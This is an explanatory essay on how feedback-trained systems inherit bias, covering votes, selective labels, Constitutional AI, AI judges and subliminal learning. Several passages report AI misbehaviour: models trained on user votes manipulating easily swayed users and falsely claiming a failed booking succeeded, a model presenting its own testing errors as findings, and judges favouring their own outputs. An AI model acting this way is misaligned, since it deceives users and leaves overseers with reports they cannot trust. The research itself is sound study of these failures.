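The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, and found that ratings differed among the three kinds. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. People who had acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average. These users often expressed regret, and some who had sent a message Claude drafted said things such as "it wasn't me". Votes can therefore record a harm that the user has noticed, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to vote against the chatbot that confirmed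 that belief.

The study is limited evidence of what people prefer. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have approved of Claude's patience or clear writing despite the flattery. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Anthropic estimated that they occurred in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject.

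The conversations users rate may differ from ordinary ones, and the difference can change over time. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during the year. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possible explanation they offer is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes. If fewer people vote to complain about broken code, emotional conversations make up more of the votes, even if users talk about their feelings no more than before and want the same things from the model.

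The researchers then tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude had the same leaning. They wrote 360 requests designed to get a model to mislead or take over from the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, harmful answers would have won more often if the reward model favoured them and less often if it reliably discouraged them, but their share of wins barely changed.

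The reward model did not strongly favour these answers, which is better than the votes alone would suggest. But it sometimes rated a harmful answer above a better one, even though it had learned to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. The requests were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Users who are easily swayed

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what training on user votes might do in an extreme case. They trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use.

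Even when only 2% of the simulated users voted this way, the model learned to identify them from cues in their descriptions and earlier messages. It encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice.

An outvoted minority would normally have little effect, but a chatbot can give different answers to different people. If it can recognise the 2%, only their votes count in its conversations with them. Using paid raters reduces this risk, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. Memory of past conversations gives a model more information with which to recognise people. OpenAI says that memory has made flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

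Williams and colleagues tried two corrections. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but sometimes produced a subtler problem. In one task, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. A model trained on their votes learned to claim that the booking had gone through. With the filter in place, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

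Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the damage. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the therapy model scored the same on these tests as it had before training. Testing for flattery with typical users could therefore miss a model that flatters only users who are easily swayed.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't show what commercial chatbots have learned. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm, and they acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The Claude ratings make one of their assumptions more plausible, since some real users approve of conversations that may mislead them.

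A single user can also deliberately change a model's answers for everyone by voting, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025).

### Using votes after GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI still described user votes as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to add tests for flattery before each release and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.

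Changing the reward may not be enough to remove a habit that users have encouraged. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. The team now cleans those conversations as well.

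A written complaint contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected real conversations in which users told a chatbot what was wrong with its answer, then had models revise the answers with and without the user's remark. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the remark and 70% without it. A small model fixed it 53% of the time with the remark and 26% without it. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

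The researchers also asked a model to choose between the two revisions. When only the revision that used the remark had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer that replaced its users with such a judge would therefore lose some of what they know. But only 47.9% of the remarks contained a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. A person who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan is talking about their own diet, and a model that applied the remark to all users would serve most of them worse.

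OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure than a vote. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals, such as whether someone still uses the product weeks later, are difficult to connect to particular answers. Continued use is also a doubtful measure of satisfaction, since OpenAI reportedly decided to release the flattering model partly because it had evidence that users kept coming back.

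A developer could instead ask users weeks later whether the advice had helped. This should catch more of the cases that users come to regret, such as sending a message they wish they had not sent. It would help less when a chatbot has convinced a user of something false, because most of the users Sharma and colleagues found in that position still believed it afterward.

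## Learning from admissions officers, judges and doctors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over one of his tasks, deciding which applicants to interview. The school turned down about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone. About 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so this first screening settled most cases. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and wrote rules to reproduce their choices. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently than people did.

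*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that Franglen adjusted the program until, in 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but like a modern value learner, the program got its standards from a record of human choices.

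In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office where an administrator was running the program. *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how he asked the administrator to enter the same applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Lower scores were better, so only the man would get an interview. The 18-point gap equals the sum of two penalties IEEE Spectrum reports: 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman.

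Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Of about 2,000 applicants a year, as many as 60 may have been denied an interview because of their sex or origin. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

Franglen's test could not have revealed the problem, because it measured agreement with the selectors. If the selectors would have turned down the same 60 applicants (3% of 2,000), a program without the penalties would have agreed with them less often and so looked worse.

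*A blot on the profession* points out that the program added no new bias. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, with non-European names making up 12% of its students, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. The program made the selectors' bias easy to demonstrate, because anyone using it could change two entries and compare the scores, which is impossible with a human selector. But someone still had to look for the bias and object to it. A senior committee had reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong with it, and when the administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

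### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

A program can learn from the outcomes of decisions instead of copying the decisions themselves. A medical school could predict which applicants will pass their exams, for example, and a court could predict which defendants will return for trial. But the school has exam results only for the students it admitted, and the court learns whether a defendant will return only if a judge releases them. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whether the outcome is observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, lending, tax auditing and wildlife conservation.

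The missing outcomes would matter less if people made these decisions at random. Suppose some young defendants seem calm in court and others make threats, but their files are identical. The judge releases only the calm ones, and nearly all of them return for trial. A program trained on the files and outcomes will rate young defendants as safe to release, including those who make threats.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this problem in American bail decisions. They relied on courts assigning cases to judges roughly at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100, and 14 of those 80 fail to appear in court. A program ranks the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk and jails the 10 riskiest. The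 outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, because the lenient judge released them. If only 12 of them failed to appear, the program chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did. This method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, because nobody knows what the 10 defendants that judge jailed would have done if released.

In simulations, using a program's risk predictions to decide whom to release cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider, but other categories also fell, including violent crime. The program could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

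A program trained to copy the judges would give each defendant the decision that judges usually make in similar cases. It would average out the judges' random errors, and the researchers found that a model of the judges' decisions outperformed the judges. But it would also misjudge any kind of case that most judges misjudge, whereas a program trained on outcomes can rank those defendants correctly.

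Predicting an outcome isn't enough to decide what to do about it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care about things other than the outcome the program predicts, such as racial inequity. In the first of their two main results, the program also jails people at the same rate as the judges, so if the judges jail too many people, the program will too.

### When biased decisions produce the opposite bias

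*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that a program trained on the records of prejudiced people can either share their prejudice or favor the group they were prejudiced against, depending on what it learns to predict. Its main example is police officers who search pedestrians for contraband and are more willing to search black people than white people.

Suppose there are 100 white and 100 black pedestrians, and 14 in each group carry contraband. In each group, 20 people act nervously and 10 of them carry contraband, as do 4 of the 80 calm people. Officers notice nervousness but don't record it. They search every black pedestrian but only the nervous white ones. The table shows what a program would learn about each group.

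| What the program predicts | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband, from searches only | 50% | 14% |
| Whether officers search the person | 20% | 100% |
| Whether officers search the person and find contraband | 10% | 14% |

A program trained on the results of searches would direct officers towards white pedestrians, because the white people in its data had already aroused suspicion, while the black people are an ordinary cross-section. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. A program trained to copy the officers' decisions inherits their bias, as does one that counts everyone they didn't search as innocent. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring software often copies human decisions, and that some medical studies count undetected cases as negative.

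The same reversal can happen when prejudice reduces the number of records about a group. A manager who sets a higher bar for black applicants hires fewer of them, but those hired tend to be better in ways their CVs don't show. A program trained on employees' performance then predicts that black applicants will perform better than white applicants with similar CVs. If Franglen had trained his program on the exam results of admitted students, it might have favoured women and applicants with non-European names for the same reason.

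Rambachan and Roth also simulated the effect with records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as information hidden from the program. They deleted some searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, the program trained on the results of the searches placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two placed more.

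A program that reverses the officers' bias can still be inaccurate. In the example, the first program is wrong about white pedestrians, whose real rate is 14%. The proof also assumes that the officers use information missing from the data and that their bias works like an extra reward for searching black people. Rambachan and Roth say that discrimination based on stereotypes might have other effects. If the program is barred from using race, it may or may not reverse the bias, depending on how well other entries in the data reveal race.

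The proof also assumes that the recorded outcome is true. If officers plant evidence on black pedestrians or overlook contraband on white ones, the recorded results of the searches are biased. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls this label bias and distinguishes it from selection bias, which depends on whose outcomes are recorded.

One way to correct for selection is to give more weight to the outcomes of people who were unlikely to be selected. If judges release a tenth of the defendants with a certain kind of file, each one released can count as ten. But a few unusual cases can then change the estimate a lot, and if judges never release such defendants, there are no outcomes to weight. A decision-maker can get these missing outcomes by sometimes deciding at random. A bank can approve a few doubtful loans to see who repays, but a court that released dangerous defendants to improve its data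 would put people at risk.

### Health spending as a measure of need

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use programs to pick patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. One widely used program ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) checked the program's scores against the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

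The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. But care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had more difficulty getting care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the program's cutoff for automatically recommending extra help, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

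Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score. The researchers estimated that the share would be 46.5% if patients of both groups had to be equally sick to qualify. They also trained new versions of the program on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the program's manufacturer, the researchers then found that a measure combining health and cost reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

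Poverty, distance and distrust can all keep a sick person's medical spending low, so this could happen without any doctor being prejudiced. The designers chose spending because it was already in the records, and a program that predicted it perfectly would still have sent help to the wrong people.

An outcome can also reflect other people's decisions. Whether police arrest a released defendant depends partly on where they patrol, so a program that predicts arrests may learn patterns of policing as well as crime. A prejudiced officer has less influence over whether a defendant misses a court date.

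### Asking for facts and asking for verdicts

When suitable records don't exist, developers may pay people to label examples. Asking these people about facts and letting a program apply the rule seems safer than asking them about right and wrong. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two methods give the same verdicts.

Researchers wrote rules for four settings, including a dress code and a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats. Some participants saw a picture and said whether it had a certain feature, such as an aggressive-looking dog. Others saw the rule that banned this feature and said whether the picture broke it. People asked about the feature flagged more pictures than people asked about the rule, even though anything with the feature breaks the rule and the answers should logically match. The average gap ranged from about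 8 percentage points for clothing to about 20 for dogs.

Programs trained on the factual labels were harsher than programs trained on the verdicts. A landlord who used one of the harsher programs would turn away dogs that people applying the same rule would let in. In the study, the choice of question could affect a program's performance more than the amount of training data did.

People seem to give the benefit of the doubt when they know that someone will be penalised. Factual labels leave out this leniency, which may be part of good judgment. Verdicts include it, but they can also include favouritism, because a judge may be more lenient towards people like himself.

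### Hurried choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people show more prejudice in quick choices than in slow ones, so programs trained on quick choices should be more biased.

In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films to watch. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. About half the participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The rest had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty. The unhurried participants chose films recommended by someone of their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points.

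The researchers then trained one program on each set of choices and had both rank films for the same new users. The program trained on unhurried choices placed own-group recommendations about 1 position higher than the others, while the one trained on hurried choices placed them 2.7 positions higher.

Ranking can make a slight preference visible. If people are almost equally likely to choose any of ten films, a name that adds one percentage point to a film's chances can lift it past several others. People look at the top of the list first, which gives the favoured films a further advantage.

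A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The men's choices showed no significant preference for their own group in either condition, and the estimated preference was slightly smaller in hurried choices (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the program trained on hurried choices again favored the men's group more, by 3.3 positions against 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that a program averages over many choices, so a bias too small to detect in individual choices can appear in its rankings. This accounts for the bias in both programs, but not for why it was larger in the one trained on hurried choices.

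They also examined how Facebook ranks News Feed posts and friend suggestions. People scroll past friends' posts quickly, but say they think harder about whom to add as a friend. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even among posts users said they wanted to see equally. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India between Hindus and Muslims. The two systems differ in other ways, so hurry may not be the cause of the bias.

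Many professionals decide quickly. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that automates a radiologist. The program predicts the diagnosis the radiologist makes in the moment, but the hospital wants the one the radiologist would reach on reflection. The hospital could have several radiologists reread a sample of scans without time pressure and give those readings more weight in training, though this would cost far more than using the readings it already has.

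### A judge who fears blame

Experts can also decide carefully and still serve an interest of their own. Suppose that releasing a defendant before trial is worth 1 to society, counting the defendant's liberty and the cost of jail. If the defendant harms someone, the cost to society is 5. With a risk of harm p, the value of release is

value to society = 1 − 5p

This is positive when the risk is below 20%, so a judge who served only the public would release everyone below that level. But a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face hostile headlines or lose an election. If the judge counts this as a further cost of 5, the calculation becomes

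value to the judge = 1 − 10p

Now the judge releases only defendants with a risk below 10%. A program that assumes the judge faithfully serves the public will use that cut-off to infer how much harm society suffers when a released defendant does harm. The benefit of release is 1, so the program calculates the harm as 1 / 0.10 = 10, twice its true value.

Releasing a defendant with a 15% risk of harm is worth +0.25 to society, but the program calculates −0.5 and recommends jail. A program that copied the judge's decisions would make the same mistake, but one that has inferred a value from them can also repeat it in decisions the judge never made. Suppose a supervision scheme costs 0.8 per released person and cuts the risk of harm by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.5, which is less than the scheme costs, but the program values it at 1.0 and recommends the scheme.

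Most judges face the same kind of blame, so they can share this bias. The blame is also one-sided, for a reason connected to selective labels. If a judge releases someone dangerous, the harm is public, but if a judge jails someone who would have done no harm, nobody finds out. Doctors face a similar imbalance, since a patient may sue over a missed tumour but seldom over an unnecessary scan.

Training on outcomes can improve the estimate that a defendant's risk is 15%, but it can't determine the cut-off for release. A judge who sincerely gave harm to society a weight of 10 would release the same people, so the decisions alone can't separate fear of blame from concern for victims. Researchers could look for judges whose exposure to blame changes, for example as an election approaches or after they announce their retirement. If their cut-off moved while the defendants stayed the same, the change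 would be evidence of self-interest. A legislature could instead state how much risk is acceptable, so that the program would not have to infer it from judges.

### Language models in the same jobs

General-purpose language models now face similar decisions without having trained mainly on court files or hiring records. They don't reproduce one human pattern consistently.

Some of the biases that language models show in medicine resemble familiar inequalities. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's sociodemographic details. The models recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for patients described as rich than for the same patients described as poor. They also recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients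 six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent supported. The judges had responded to sympathy but hardly to precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Prompting did not make it decide more like the judges. Whether GPT-4o's approach is an improvement depends on whether the judges' sympathy was a weakness or a proper part of judging.

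In hiring, AI models can show the opposite bias to people. Experiments that send matched applications to American employers have often found that applicants with typically white names hear back more often than those with typically black names. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had commercial and open models screen CVs. When the task included realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

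The selection effect that Rambachan and Roth describe is unlikely to be the cause, since nobody had trained these models on the performance of past employees. Later training against prejudice may have overcorrected, but the experiment did not test this. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed in realistic ones. Neutralising race and gender in a model's internal activity worked better, usually bringing the gap below 1 percentage point. Fein and colleagues used a similar method on reward models' length bias.

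## When models replace raters: AI feedback and synthetic data

Language models now also do the work of paid raters. In AI feedback, a developer asks a model which of two answers is better and trains another model on its choice. Models also write some of the training text, which is called synthetic data. In both cases, the model applies standards it learned from human text and ratings, so the faults of those writers and raters can reach the next model.

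### How Constitutional AI worked

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an influential early example of AI feedback, Anthropic trained an assistant to handle harmful requests without human labels identifying harmful answers. Crowdworkers had rewarded the company's earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests, so it often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation.

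The new method began with a model that raters had trained only to be helpful. Researchers gave it a request meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an app. They then asked it to criticise its answer according to a written principle, and its criticism was that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking.

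The researchers had the model criticize and rewrite its answer four times for each of 182,831 requests, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. The criticisms were often inaccurate. In one, after a question about shoplifting, the model wrote that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, though the conversation involved no children. The first rewrite still usually removed most of the harmful content.

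In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each request. A judging model received the request, both answers and a principle from another list of 16, then chose one answer. Under one principle, it chose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. A reward model learned from these 182,831 comparisons about harm and from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Training then continued as it does with human raters.

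When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up nearly certain, and a model trained on its choices gave extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label trains the reward model to score one answer 4.6 higher than the other, compared with only 0.4 higher for a 60% label.

Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. But too much training made it harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valued". The researchers reduced this partly by rewriting some principles to discourage accusing or overreacting.

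The comparison with human labels is not entirely fair. Anthropic had asked the people who produced the older labels only to pick the less harmful answer, while the people who tested the finished assistants had instructions to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. Giving the original raters those instructions might have removed some of the evasiveness too.

### The people behind the judge

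People still influenced every step. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles, which Bai and colleagues say were chosen ad hoc and should be redeveloped by a wider group. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests and decided which answers were helpful. The judging model learned what the words in the principles mean from pretraining text that people wrote. When it reasoned step by step, the judging model was also one that had already been trained on raters' feedback.

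A vague principle leaves most of the decision to the judge model. Suppose developers had used talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, to compare two answers to an interracial couple who want to marry. If the principle had been to pick the answer a wise and ethical person would give, talkie might well have chosen the one that warned the couple against marrying. An explicit instruction to ignore race would have left less room for what it had learned from old books, but someone would have had to think of including it.

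Developers now divide the work of rating answers between people and models in different ways. Meta's team for AI characters takes its main reward from trained annotators, while talkie's developers had Claude judge how well their model followed instructions. Increasingly, people write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a model checks each one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that developers use rubrics both to test models and to reward them in training. HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, has 48,562 criteria, all written by people.

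Anthropic still has a constitution for Claude and also uses judging models in its safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the constitution's standard that Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The post also describes an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judging model scored, on a written scale from 1 to 10, how much Mythos's awareness of being tested affected its choices. In arrangements like these, people write the standard and a model interprets it in each case.

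### A preference for its own writing

One bias a judging model can add is self-preference, a tendency to favour its own answers. To measure it, researchers have to rule out that the model's answers really are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give that same answer, so the answer's quality cannot explain any difference.

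Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check. Twelve models answered requests with instructions such as "no commas" and wrote code for problems with automatic tests. Each model then judged whether the answers met the criteria. Among the answers that failed, the researchers compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for five judges, with results from HealthBench in the last column.

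| Judge | Written instructions | Code | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The bias varies widely, and some judges rate their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. GPT-5's ratio for code is high, at 20, but it compares rare mistakes, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were right. Its ratio for written instructions is too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

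Some of these mistakes may come from misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write faulty code, then misunderstand the problem in the same way when it checks the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for the wrong answers of an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remained when they accounted for task difficulty and judge quality.

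Medical answers can't be checked automatically, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. Self-preference shifted scores on HealthBench by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. The bias was larger on criteria about communication or sending people to emergency care than on those about accuracy. If self-preference is strongest where the standard is vague, it may be particularly strong on moral questions, though the study did not test them.

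Telling a model who wrote an answer can also bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. Among selections of equal quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Hiding authorship should therefore remove part of the bias, but a judge may still recognise or prefer its own writing style.

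More capable models are not necessarily fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues examined 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the problem when it gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model can also miss its own mistakes. In an experiment from the group's previous round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra allowed the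 models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

These tests come from one organisation, whose staff set the standard for good work, but they suggest a risk for training. If a developer lets a model choose between human-written and machine-written examples, the model may discard the human ones even when they are better, and its successor will have less human work to learn from.

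Self-preference in this sense could not affect the comparisons in Constitutional AI, because one model wrote both answers. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. A judge that favors predictable wording could still prefer one of two answers by the same model for that reason alone.

An AI judge can also show a human weakness more strongly than people do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, commercial chatbots favoured answers that agreed with the user far more often than people did, so using the chatbots in place of those people would have added a bias towards flattery.

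Pombal and colleagues found that, on written instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families lowered self-preference and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Some bias remained, and judges from different families can also share mistakes, as the nine models on Kohli's panel did.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In an experiment described in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without that instruction, on the numbers. The training raised the rate at which the student named the owl as its favourite animal by 48 percentage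 points.

The numbers contained no mention of owls. But the instruction slightly changed which numbers the teacher wrote, and the student had to change to match them. Researchers suspect that the model's tendencies to write certain numbers and to favor certain animals are linked, so that training one also changes the other. Cloud and colleagues found that teachers trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

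Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could pass a trait from one model to another if their meaning was fixed. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to faithfully paraphrase sentences on subjects such as microscopes. They also told one version of the teacher to love a particular animal, and gave another version no such instruction. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored too low or used words associated with the animal. They then trained student models on 10,000 paraphrases and asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

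The table shows how many percentage points more often students chose an animal when their teacher loved it than when their teacher was neutral.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

In the hostile condition, the teacher had to paraphrase claims like "dolphins are vicious bullies." The student came to like dolphins anyway. A developer who read these paraphrases for signs of bias would have found none, or signs of the opposite bias.

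The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the study used only one model. People checked only some of the paraphrases, which a model had flagged, to see whether they kept the meaning of the originals. The two models that scored the paraphrases came from OpenAI, like the teacher, so they might have missed the same subtle changes of tone.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of training. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Each large table of parameters W in the model becomes

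new W = original W + (α / r) × B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 66,000, or 0.4% as many.

The researchers repeated the experiment with numbers, mainly on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. An untrained student chose the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the student chose the wolf 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The rates for other animals also rose and then fell, but peaked at different ranks. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

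The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The student had trained with a standard opening instruction that identified it as Qwen. Without that instruction in the test, the rank-32 student chose the wolf only 13% of the time. In some cases, though, the formatting markers that surround every message were enough on their own to produce the effect.

The two studies may both be right. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it works. If the service uses a method like LoRA, their result fits Nief and colleagues' explanation, but if it adjusts the whole model, the explanation is incomplete. Nief and colleagues could not test OpenAI's models because the method is undisclosed, and they studied numbers rather than paraphrases.

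Subliminal learning has been shown to happen, but for now it seems unlikely to explain most of the bias that models pass to each other. The clearest results require a teacher and student that began as the same model, and the effect is fragile, at least in open models. The risk is therefore greater for a company that fine-tunes a model on data generated by a copy of it than for one that mixes text from many sources into pretraining. Gisler and colleagues expect realistic data to carry traits more openly, through what the text says. For example, a teacher that has learned from raters to prefer agreeable answers will write agreeable answers, and its student can copy them.

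### Bias over several generations

A slight bias can become a large one if each model helps to train the next. Suppose a judge scores warm answers 0.1 higher than equally good plain ones, and the developer trains with a β of 0.5. By the formula for a fully optimized model, training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(0.1/0.5), or about 1.22. The developer then starts the next model from this one and trains it with the same judge.

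| Rounds of training | Model that began at 50% | Model that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

The penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent this, because the starting model changes each round. The share of warm answers never rises by more than about 5 percentage points in a round, so anyone looking at a single round would see little change.

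Fresh human text can halt the drift. Suppose the developer retrains the model before each round on an equal mix of human answers, 50% of them warm, and answers from the previous model. The share of warm answers then levels off at about 60%. Training each new model only on the original human text before its round would keep the share at 55%. The bias could grow faster than in the table if each new model became the judge for the next and favored warm answers more strongly than the judge before it. Pombal and colleagues warn of such a loop, in which models improve according to their own preferences without getting better at the task.

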